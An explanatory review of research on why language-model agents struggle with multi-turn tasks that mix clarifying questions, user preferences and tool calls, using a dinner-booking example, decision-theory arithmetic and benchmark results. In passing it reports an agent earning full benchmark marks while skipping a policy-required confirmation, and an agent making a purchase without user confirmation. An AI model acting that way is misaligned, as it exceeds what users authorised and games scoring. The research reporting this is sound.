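# Why language-model agents struggle with long multi-turn tasks that combine clarification, personalisation and tool use

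## What these tasks ask of an agent and how success is scored

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A chat assistant is a language model whose continuations serve as replies. The model becomes an agent when it is given functions, such as a calendar search or a restaurant's booking form, that it can use over many steps while exchanging messages with a user until a task is done. Each use of a function is a tool call, and the databases, applications and services that tool calls read and change make up the agent's environment. Software around the model carries out the calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent therefore tests both the model and this software.

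Agents do best when one message contains the whole task, a setting known as single-turn, but people seldom write such messages. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: users start a request before they have settled what they want, they work out the rest as the conversation goes on, and they hint at some wishes for social or strategic reasons. A personal assistant therefore has to ask for missing details (clarification), fit its choices to one person's preferences (personalisation) and operate tools whose effects persist, and it often has to do all three in one task. Agents that do well with complete instructions succeed less often and less consistently on such tasks.

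### A dinner for four

A user writes to an assistant, "Book dinner for four on Friday." This request is underspecified because it omits details the agent needs to act correctly, such as the restaurant, the time and who is coming.

The agent first makes a tool call to its memory module, which stores information about the user outside the conversation. It learns that the user has eaten at the same Italian restaurant on most Fridays this year, usually sits down at eight, and once told the agent to book a private room whenever a client is coming. A second tool call, to the restaurant's booking service, shows that the kitchen stays open until eleven, a table for four is free at eight, and the private room is free only at half past seven.

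The agent now has a value for every field on the booking form and could book the table. Instead, it asks the user whether a client is coming and, if so, whether half past seven would work for the private room. The user answers yes to both. The agent books the room, the service returns a confirmation number, and the agent reports the booking. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results is the trajectory of this attempt.

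The agent needed information from four sources. The request gave the day, the meal and the number of guests. The user profile, a record of facts and preferences about one user, gave the restaurant, the usual hour and the rule about private rooms. The environment contained the opening hours and free tables. Only the user knew whether a client was coming.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents from Ohio State University and Apple, classifies each detail missing from a request as either inferable from the user's past activity or "ask-only". In the paper's restaurant example, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but only the user can supply the time and party size. An agent that guesses an ask-only detail may make the wrong booking, while one that asks for an inferable detail defeats the purpose of having an assistant.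 The distinction is clearer in the test than in real life, because human reviewers revised the user's history wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. They would have had to revise evidence such as "usually at eight", which describes a habit that may not hold this Friday.

The private-room rule is a conditional preference, meaning that what the user wants depends on a fact about the occasion. The agent can remember the rule and still not know what to book, so better memory does not remove the need to ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same problem, with a user who takes strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon, and who orders a coffee for a meeting without giving the time.

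Information from different places can also conflict. Ning and colleagues include tasks in which the current instruction contradicts the user's habit, recent behaviour departs from older behaviour, or the preferred option is unavailable. For example, the user may ask for somewhere new this week or may have switched to Thai food a month ago, or the Italian restaurant may be full. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), another test of phone agents, deals with outdated information. Its instructions warn the agent that earlier facts may exist only in its memory and recent changes only on the phone, so it has to choose its source according to the question.

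*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents differ on everyday tasks, lists five ways an agent can deal with missing information: ask and wait, ask while going ahead, go ahead and flag the assumption, go ahead without flagging it, or silently leave out whatever depends on the missing fact. A flagged assumption does little harm in a written answer, since the user can read and correct it, but a booking based on one may already have cost the user a deposit. Users also differ in how they like to be asked, so how much to ask is itself a matter of personalisation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) treats this as a preference for the agent to remember: some people want every question in one message, others want one question at a time, and others want the agent to fill the gaps with safe defaults.

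### The task as a decision process

Researchers commonly describe such tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of a decision-maker that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. Chen and colleagues write it as a tuple

(S, A, O, T, r).

S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, and O is the set of observations, which are tool results and messages from the user. T describes how an action changes the state, and r is the score. At each step the agent either calls a tool or writes to the user, so A = A_tool ∪ A_dialogue. A trajectory is the alternating sequence (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …) of observations and actions.

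The state has to include the user as well as the restaurant's reservation book. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a test built on customer-service tasks, defines the state as S = S_db ⊗ S_user, which pairs a state of the databases with a state of the user. The agent sees neither directly, but reads the databases through tools and learns about the user through messages. In this test, the same database call in the same state always has the same effect, but the same message to the user can get a different reply on each run.

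The formulation is older than language-model agents. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews its use in telephone and voice systems, including ones that helped tourists find restaurants and hotels. The hidden state in these systems consists of the user's goal, the user's latest utterance and the history of the dialogue. Much of the uncertainty then came from speech recognisers, which got 15% to 30% of words wrong in noisy places. Typed text avoids most of that problem, but the user's goal is still uncertain.

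Since the state is hidden, an ideal agent would keep a belief state b, a probability for each possible state, and revise it by Bayes' rule after every action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum allows for changes in the state since the last step, P(o | s′, a) measures how well the new state explains the observation, and η scales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a quarter of this user's dinners for four have included a client. The agent searches the calendar and finds a meeting with an outside firm on Friday afternoon. Such meetings appear on 60% of the days with a client dinner and on 10% of the other days. Nothing else has changed, so the agent compares 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 with 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, and the probability of a client rises from one quarter to two thirds. The search was useful, but if the agent booked the private room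 on this evidence, it would still be wrong one time in three. Asking the user would almost certainly resolve the question, but it would interrupt them.

No practical system does this calculation in full. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized dialogue system can have more than ten billion states, and the field has relied on approximations. A language-model agent does not ordinarily keep an explicit belief state. It produces its next action from the text in its context, and it can fill in the form without first calculating that the chance of a client is two thirds.

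Information can also be lost in the agent's memory. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the memory before task i is Mᵢ = UPDATE(Mᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ), where Hᵢ is whatever the user has said and done since the previous task. During the task, the agent sees only what RETRIEVE(Mᵢ, qᵢ) returns for the request qᵢ. If the update drops the rule about clients, or retrieval fails to match it to the word "dinner", the agent has no reason to ask its question.

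The user's intent, which the agent can't observe directly, can also change during the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) represents an intent as a function with arguments, such as a restaurant search with a city and a cuisine. A user who adds "I am vegan" reveals an argument, which tells the agent more about the same intent. A user who replaces New York with Brooklyn revises the intent, and the agent must discard a value that was correct before. A user who moves from finding a restaurant to booking a table switches the function but expects the city to carry over. The user may also change the environment. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the user tools too, such as the airplane-mode switch on a phone under repair, so the agent must guide the user's actions as well as choose its own.

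### Scoring one attempt

To test agents on thousands of conversations, researchers usually replace the person with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the user. In Yao and colleagues' test, the simulated user receives a written identity, a goal and some preferences, all hidden from the agent, and it sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, gives the profile only to the simulated user and the log of past behaviour only to the agent, so the agent must infer preferences from the log or ask about them.

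Success depends on the state of the world when the task ends. In Anthropic's account, the outcome of a flight-booking task is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent tells the user. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with a correct one prepared in advance, and check that the agent's messages contain any information the user had to receive. This comparison is fair only if each task has one correct final database, so they revised the simulated user's instructions until that was true. They concede that an agent can earn full marks and still misbehave, for example by processing a return without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

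An agent can also pass this kind of scoring by luck. If it never asks about the client but guesses that it should book the private room, the database still ends up exactly right. Ning and colleagues make lucky passes less likely by choosing, where possible, ask-only values that differ from the app's default settings. They also score the agent's questions separately. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that cover a new ask-only detail. If the client's presence is the only ask-only detail, an agent that asks just about the client scores 1 on both. If it also asks which restaurant the user likes, recall stays at 1 and precision falls to one half. If it asks nothing, recall is 0.

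They also score whether the agent completed an action separately from whether the result suits the user. A table in the main room at eight would pass the action criterion because a reservation exists, but fail the personalisation criterion because it doesn't suit this user. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents in their October 2026 results, averaged 91.6% on action criteria and 69.4% on personalisation criteria, but succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks. The success rate is much lower because a task succeeds only when every criterion passes, and the average task has about five.

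### Scoring repeated attempts

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a request on one run and fail on the next. If an agent attempts the dinner task four times from the same starting point and succeeds three times, its average success, or Avg@4, is 3/4.

Two other measures answer different questions. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. The probability that all k succeed is pass^k, read "pass hat k", which Yao and colleagues introduced. From n attempts with c successes, their estimates for one task are

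pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Four attempts make six pairs. Three of the pairs consist of two successes, which gives a pass^2 of 3/6, and every pair contains at least one success, which gives a pass@2 of 1.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
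| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Four attempts give only a rough estimate of how reliably an agent completes a single task. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would succeed on all four about 32% of the time, but this record gives an estimate of zero. Benchmarks therefore average the estimates over many tasks.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency, which matters a good deal to users. An agent that always succeeds on 75 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 25 has the same average as one with a 75% chance on every task, but pass^4 is 75% for the first and about 32% for the second. A user can learn which dinners the first agent fails to book and book those by hand, but has to check every booking the second agent makes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the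 success rate on that task. The score is 1 for an agent that always or never succeeds and 0 for one that succeeds half the time, so the first agent gets 1 and the second 0.25. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that reliability, which includes this consistency, had improved much less than accuracy.

An assistant that makes bookings needs a high pass^k. A programmer can let an agent write four versions of a function, run the tests and keep the version that passes, so pass@k is the right measure for that work. A dinner booking has no such test. Each attempt changes the restaurant's bookings, so four attempts may leave four reservations, and the room may not get a real check until the client arrives. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and three correct purchases on other attempts would not have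 undone it. Pass^k repeats one request from one starting point, so it measures whether the same request reliably leads to the same dinner, but not whether the agent can handle the four different requests that a month of Fridays brings.

### Three meanings of "long"

The dinner task was short by any measure, with two user messages, three tool calls and one session. Researchers call a task long when any one of these numbers is large, and what a result means depends on which one it is.

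A task can have many user turns. Tack and colleagues run conversations of seven user turns, in which the user adds details, changes them and moves on to new tasks. In most of their coding runs, the agent can make up to 100 tool calls per turn. The dinner request would also take several turns if the user added a guest, moved it to Saturday and then asked for another part of town. Requests that the user has replaced stay in the conversation, and the agent has to stop acting on them.

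A task can instead have many tool steps and hardly any conversation. Ning and colleagues' agents took between 21 and 26 actions per task on average and asked the user fewer than 0.4 questions. For example, an agent might have to search twenty restaurants' websites because Friday is fully booked. Pages of results then separate the agent from the original request, and a mistake on an early page can spoil everything after it.

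A task can also be one of many sessions with the same user. Chen and colleagues give each simulated user at least ten tasks in order, with preferences that appear, change or lapse in between. Booking Friday dinners for a year is a series of this kind. If the user mentions the rule about clients once, in January, the agent has to keep it through every memory update until a client next comes to dinner. An agent that gets through twenty booking sites without a mistake may still have lost that rule by June.

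## Theory: why asking, personalising and acting are harder together

Researchers offer several explanations for failures on tasks like the Friday dinner. Long tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. The agent must also decide whether to ask the user a question, which depends on how much information it has about the user and how much harm its tools can do. Training may also contribute if it leads a model to favour replies that look finished. Simple arithmetic shows how each explanation works and where it has problems.

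### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a rule for questions: ask when the chance of guessing wrong, times the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong booking and c the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) · L > c.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to a dinner with friends and 0.3 to a dinner with a client. A wrong booking causes the user 10 units of trouble, and a question causes 1. If the agent books the ordinary table, which suits only the dinner with friends, the expected trouble is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. That is more than the 1 unit from asking, so the agent should ask. With these values, booking without asking is better only once the agent is more than 90% sure.

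A user profile can give the agent that confidence. If it shows that 19 of the user's last 20 Friday dinners were with friends, the agent may estimate a 0.95 chance that the next one will be too. The expected loss from booking without asking then falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and a question would waste the user's time.

But suppose those 20 dinners date from last winter, and the user has since moved to a sales job and now brings a client on three Fridays in ten. The agent reads the same profile, arrives at the same 0.95 and books the ordinary table. The true expected cost is 3 again, but the agent can't detect the mistake from its calculation, because it uses the same numbers for both users.

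An agent could allow for this if it knew what share of profiles are out of date. If one in five is out of date, the chance of error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1, at which point asking and acting are equally good. If the share is higher, the agent should ask every user, including those whose profiles are still correct.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the calibration and discrimination of an agent's confidence. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, the tasks it is 80% sure of succeed 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than its failures. If half of all profiles were stale, an agent that was 95% sure of every booking would be right 82.5% of the time. A calibration test over many users would reveal this overconfidence, but the agent could not use its confidence to decide which users to ask, because it would be equally confident about every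 booking.

The simple rule assumes that every error costs the same and that the answer settles the matter. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general version for agents that talk to people. If b is again the agent's belief state, θ one possible intent and U(θ, a) the worth of action a under that intent, then acting now is worth

V(b) = maxₐ E[U(θ, a)],

and a question q is worth

VoI(q) = Σₖ πₖ · V(bₖ) − V(b) − c(q).

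Here πₖ is the probability of the k-th possible reply, and bₖ is the belief the agent would hold after hearing it. In the dinner example, the best action now is worth −3, the best action after an answer is worth 0, and the penalty for asking is 1, so the question's net value is 2. The method has a language model write a few candidate questions, imagine likely replies to each and estimate these quantities. The agent asks the best question if its net value is positive, and repeats the process until no question is worth asking or it has reached its limit.

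The general version also applies when one error is worse than the other. Suppose that giving friends the private room has a loss of only 2, because they have to come half an hour early. The private room then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, against 3 for the ordinary table. An agent that had to guess should book the private room, even though the guest is less likely to be a client. Asking is still best, but only by 0.4.

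This arithmetic dates back to at least 2000, when the conference paper *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* used it to choose questions for an automated receptionist. The paper noted that an exact answer would require considering every possible sequence of observations. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) trained a neural network to rank questions about an online post by how much more complete the likely answers would make the post. Language models have made it possible to apply the idea to open-ended requests because they can propose the intents, questions and replies in words.

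*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests REVOIR, the most developed recent version, on ambiguous questions and household task planning. Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces the agent's uncertainty, which can be a poor choice because the answer may not affect what the agent should do. Suppose the fourth guest is equally likely to be Anna or Ben. Asking which one it is would yield one bit of information, while asking about the client, where the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, would yield about 0.88 bits. An agent that maximises information would therefore ask about the guest, even though Anna and Ben would sit at the same table.

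On the household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and did about six points better than an agent that always asked. These results come from simulated users, and REVOIR relied on a language model's estimates of what the user might want and how they might reply. The simulated user did differ from the agent's internal model of the user, so the agent could not succeed simply by predicting itself.

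Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider users who can correct the agent after it acts. Let d be the probability that the user notices an error in time and r the cost of putting it right. The expected cost of acting is then

(1 − p) · [d · r + (1 − d) · L].

This example again uses p = 0.7, with d = 0.9. If the agent is only drafting an invitation and the penalty for a correction is 1, the expected penalty for acting is 0.3 × (0.9 + 1) = 0.57, and the agent should write the draft without asking. If it is making a booking with a deposit and the penalty for a correction is 5, the expected penalty for acting is 0.3 × (4.5 + 1) = 1.65, and it should ask. In the experiments on ambiguous questions, where the penalty for a correction was low, REVOIR often estimated that a clarifying question would bring no benefit.

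The three skills therefore depend on one another. The agent's knowledge of the user determines p, the effects of its tools determine L and r, and the agent needs all three values to decide whether to ask. Testing each skill separately would not reveal that an agent words its questions well but asks them at the wrong times because it trusts an old profile or overlooks a cancellation fee.

Agents probably struggle most with predicting the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models predict the results of actions, separates models of the environment from models of the user. It cites an experiment in which language models predicted the next state of structured text games with about 99% accuracy. Those games have fixed rules, but a person's preferences and intentions do not, and several replies to the same question may be equally plausible.

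*LHAW* offers a practical shortcut. In this study of long workplace and coding tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each detail in an instruction for criticality, meaning whether the task would fail without it, and for guessability, meaning whether the agent could infer it. They rank details by

criticality × (1 − guessability),

which is roughly the cost of an error times the chance of making it. They leave the cost of asking, which includes interruption, delay and lost trust, to be weighed separately. They also found that vague wording can be harder for agents than a missing detail. Faced with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a complete gap sometimes prompted them to ask. The value of a question can't help an agent that does not see that there is anything to ask about.

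### When small failure rates multiply

A second explanation needs no mistaken decision at all. Suppose an agent asks for what it needs 90% of the time, applies the user's preferences correctly 85% of the time and operates its tools correctly 95% of the time. These are invented figures, and each would look respectable in a test of one skill. If the three are independent, the agent handles a request correctly with probability

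0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73.

If the user then moves the dinner to Saturday and asks for a taxi home, the task has three linked requests, and the chance of getting all of them right is 0.73³, or about 39%.

Independence means that success at one thing does not change the chance of success at the next, and there is little reason to expect it here. With the same three rates, a single request could succeed anywhere from 70% of the time, if the failures never overlap, to 85%, if they overlap as much as possible. For three requests that each succeed 73% of the time, the chance that all three succeed ranges from 18% to 73%. Positive correlation, in which the same tasks tend to fail in several ways at once, moves the result towards the top of the range.

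Errors can carry over from one request to the next. If the agent books the wrong restaurant, it will send the taxi to the wrong address. This reduces the number of partial successes, but the chance that all three requests succeed stays at 38% as long as each has a 73% chance when the earlier ones have gone well. If one failure ruins everything after it, the average success rate per request drops from 73% to about 55%.

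Pu and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether missing details reduce success independently. They took tool-use tasks that leading models could complete with full instructions, removed one or two details, and measured pass@3. The table shows three models that solved every task before the removals, tested without the option to ask questions. If the effects were independent, the success rate with two details missing would be the square of the rate with one missing.

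| Model | One detail missing | Two missing, if independent | Two missing, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 20.0% | 40.3% |

Multiplying the success rates predicts the result for Claude Opus 4.5 quite well but gives much too low a figure for the other two models. The tasks with one missing detail were not matched to those with two, so the comparison can't give an exact correlation, but it is a reason not to treat the product as a forecast.

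Long software tasks are a more serious problem for the argument. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

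Length alone cannot explain why agents fail at these tasks. Suppose a task were a chain of independent one-minute steps, and failing any step meant failing the task. An agent that completed 1,620 steps in a row half the time would have to succeed at each one with a probability of about 99.96%, so it would manage a ten-minute restaurant booking more than 99% of the time. Yet Claude Opus 5 succeeded on fewer than half of Ning and colleagues' phone tasks, which took agents about two dozen actions.

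*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of METR's earlier data, also counts against a constant risk of failure per minute. It covers the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and finds that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the risk were constant, an agent that succeeded on 97% of three-minute tasks would succeed on only 74% of 30-minute ones. Below two minutes and above 30, longer tasks were harder. Length therefore does matter for software tasks, but it matters least for those about as long as an errand someone might give an assistant.

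Some of the contrast comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its standard tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that agents do worse on messier ones. The human testers generally receive the same instructions as the agents, so neither needs to know a particular person's habits. Even on these tasks, the results of repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50% and its chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts at a task (pass^3) is 37.5%, compared with 12.5% if the attempts were independent.

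Agents may do so well on long software tasks partly because they can find and repair their mistakes. A failing program usually produces an error message, which the agent can read before changing the code and trying again. Misreading a user's preference produces no such error. For example, a restaurant's booking service returns a confirmation number whether or not the table suits the user, so the agent continues without noticing its mistake.

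Two agents that make mistakes equally often could still differ greatly in how often they reach a clean result, depending on how many mistakes they repair. If a task takes 20 decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, an agent that notices and repairs nine errors in ten has a 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, chance of finishing with no errors left. For an agent that notices none, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

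This is an argument, not an experimental finding, though some evidence fits it. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and models were weaker on these than on coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But even when an examiner can check a task's answer, the agent does not always get feedback as it works, so these results don't isolate the effect of error messages.

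Software tasks aren't uniformly easy either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes internal OpenAI figures in which agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Programmers can run and test inference code too, so feedback can't be the only thing that makes a task manageable. A better test would be to correct an agent promptly and reliably whenever it misreads a preference, and measure how much of the gap disappears.

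### When training rewards only the next reply

An agent may also fail to ask because its training discouraged asking. Developers commonly train chat models on ratings of their replies. If a rater sees one request and one reply, a complete answer looks more helpful than a question, since the benefit of a question appears only after the user answers it.

The dinner example shows how the choice reverses. Let a correct booking earn 10 points and a wrong one nothing, and let a question cost 1. Booking at once earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Asking first earns −1 now and 10 on the next turn, for a total of 9. Training that looks at the whole exchange favours the question, while training that stops at the first reply compares 7 with −1 and favours the guess. If γ is the weight that training gives to the next turn, the question wins when

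−1 + 10γ > 7,

which means that γ must be above 0.8. A rater who doesn't know about the client makes matters worse, because a wrong booking then looks just as good as a right one.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found that language models do less conversational grounding (establishing mutual understanding by asking, checking and acknowledging) than people, and that training on preference ratings reduces it further. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models fail to ask clarifying questions because their replies are judged only by the conversation so far. They simulated the next turns and rated each reply by the outcome, so a question could score well if it led to a better answer.

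Developers have since trained models with rewards that extend over several turns, so current models may not all have learned from single replies. But longer rewards solve the problem only if the training tasks contain something worth asking. An agent trained on complete instructions and scored at the end gains nothing from asking a question and may lose time. Newsroom America's report also notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Arranging a dinner that suits its host is an example of both. The lack of an error message would then hinder the agent in both training and use.

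Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also point out that methods for training models to ask questions typically assume that a question burdens every user equally and, in some cases, that the conversation ends when the assistant gives an answer. Such training doesn't reward a model for learning that one user hates interruptions or that another will happily correct a draft.

Some questions help only after the current task is over. Suppose the user has never mentioned wanting a private room for client dinners, and tonight's dinner is with friends. Asking about client dinners adds a penalty of 1 and does nothing for tonight's booking. If the answer avoids an average penalty of 0.4 on each later dinner, the total saving exceeds the penalty for asking by the third. A reward calculated at the end of tonight's task would include the penalty for asking but none of the later savings.

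Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, built a test around questions of this kind. They write the value of an agent's way of asking, π, as

V(π) = E[U(τ; I*, π)] − C(π),

where τ is a future task, I* is the user's true set of preferences, U measures how well the agent does on that task and C is the cost of its questions. Each of 20 simulated users has lasting preferences that they don't volunteer. The agent first helps the user with everyday tasks and may ask about anything. Later it has to act while the user is offline, in situations where the right choice depends on one of the hidden preferences.

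Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 62 to 77 percentage points lower when they had to find out the relevant preference than when the researchers gave it to them. Instructions to ask about lasting preferences closed at most 15.5% of that gap. The test is deliberately hard on agents that don't ask, because the researchers kept only preferences that a sensible agent would not guess. About 28% of these preferences also concerned a kind of action that never came up in the selected everyday tasks, so the agent had no natural occasion to ask about them. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often real assistants go wrong, but it shows that the models could use the preferences once they had them and seldom found them out.

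Training incentives could explain that result, but it doesn't prove that they caused it. They could also explain Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' finding that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. More reasoning can make a question unnecessary, but these agents were poor at judging when further questions would help. However, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much while Gemini models asked too little. If training simply penalised questions, all of these models should ask too little. Different developers may have rewarded different habits, but that explanation can't be used to predict what any particular model will do.

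### The size of each effect

We cannot tell from theory how much each of these causes contributes. The values 0.7, 10 and 85% are invented, and modest changes to them make a wise question pointless or a good agent poor. The causes are also hard to tell apart by observing an agent. One that books the ordinary table without asking may have relied on an outdated profile, underestimated how much a mistake would matter, or learned in training that questions bring no reward, and the trajectory will look much the same in each case. Separating the causes requires experiments that keep the task fixed and change one thing at a time, beginning with how much of the instruction the user gives at the start.

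## Controlled comparisons: the same task given whole, in pieces or with details missing

Researchers can measure how much an incomplete first message hurts performance by taking a task that a model already does well and changing only when, or whether, it receives each detail. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models this way in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, named it an outstanding paper, and later teams have reused its design on newer models.

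### Cutting an instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues start from instructions that existing benchmarks state in full. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to prepare 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The researchers turn this into a sharded instruction by splitting it into pieces, or shards, that the user reveals over several turns. The first shard asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four mention his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours.

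A language model first divides each instruction into segments, then rewrites them in a conversational style and puts the user's overall aim first. The remaining pieces must make sense in any order. The researchers discard instructions with fewer than three segments. To check for lost information, they run ten trials with the original instruction, ten with the pieces joined in a list and ten with the list shuffled. They keep an instruction only if performance with each list is at least 80% of performance with the original. Two of the researchers then review every instruction by hand.

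GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It is given all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best and rewords it lightly. If the model under test asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulated user can answer with the piece that gives the number, but it reveals at most one piece per turn, however many questions the model asks. Other software components detect whether a reply contains an attempt at an answer and score each attempt. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out. The model is not told that more details are coming.

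The model's best attempt counts, so it has several chances with a sharded instruction but only one with a full instruction. This favours the sharded setting, so any loss there is harder to dismiss. In a manual check, the researchers judged about 98% of the conversations valid.

The six tasks are writing Python functions, database queries, API calls, solutions to arithmetic problems, captions for tables and summaries of about 20 documents. The API task is the closest to an agent's work because an API call is in effect a tool call. One of its instructions asks for a Spotify playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. When the instruction is split into pieces, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names the artists and finally divides the time between them. The researchers compare the calls with a reference answer, so a mistaken call loses points but has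 no lasting effect.

Laban and colleagues present the same information in five ways.

| Condition | What the user sends | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | Starting ability |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | The effect of rewording |
| Sharded | One piece per turn | The effect of gradual delivery |
| Recap | One piece per turn, then a message restating them all | Whether a late summary repairs the damage |
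| Snowball | A new piece each turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | Whether constant reminders help |

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint that if a model succeeds with the concatenated list, it has every fact it needs in wording it can use. If it then fails with the sharded version, the cause must be receiving the facts over several turns.

### How much the models lost

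Scores were lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The averages below come from the study's results for individual models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| API calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Arithmetic | 87 | 86 | 60 |
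| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

On average, the models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction score when they received the pieces together as a list, so rewording explains little of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct API calls 97.8% of the time from the full instruction and 98.1% from the list, but only 36.3% when the list arrived one item at a time.

The study's best-known figure, a 39% drop, is a relative loss. The researchers divided each sharded score by the matching full score and averaged the results. Their introduction also gives a drop of 25 points, from 90% to 65%. That is a relative loss of only 28%, so the two figures can't describe the same average. No model averaged 90 over the six tasks with full instructions, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 78. Over all models and tasks, the average fell from about 66 to about 39, a loss of 26 points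 or 40%.

Tasks can also rank differently depending on whether losses are measured in points or percentages. GPT-4.1 lost half its score on summaries, but only 13 points because it started at 26.5. On API calls it lost a third of its score, or 32 points, which a user who needs the right table booked would notice more.

Two of the 15 models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before they reply, but their performance dropped about as much as that of the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues suspect the extra length left more room for unfounded assumptions.

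### Less able or less reliable

An average can fall because a model no longer solves some tasks at all, or because it solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per condition and calculated two measures from the scores S:

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

Aptitude is how well a model performs on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap in performance between its good and bad runs on the same instruction. The researchers calculate both for each instruction, then average each measure across instructions.

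Suppose a model always solves nine of ten full instructions and never solves the tenth. Its average and its aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. When the instructions are sharded, its average drops to 60. If it always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude also falls to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude stays at 90 but its unreliability rises to 90.

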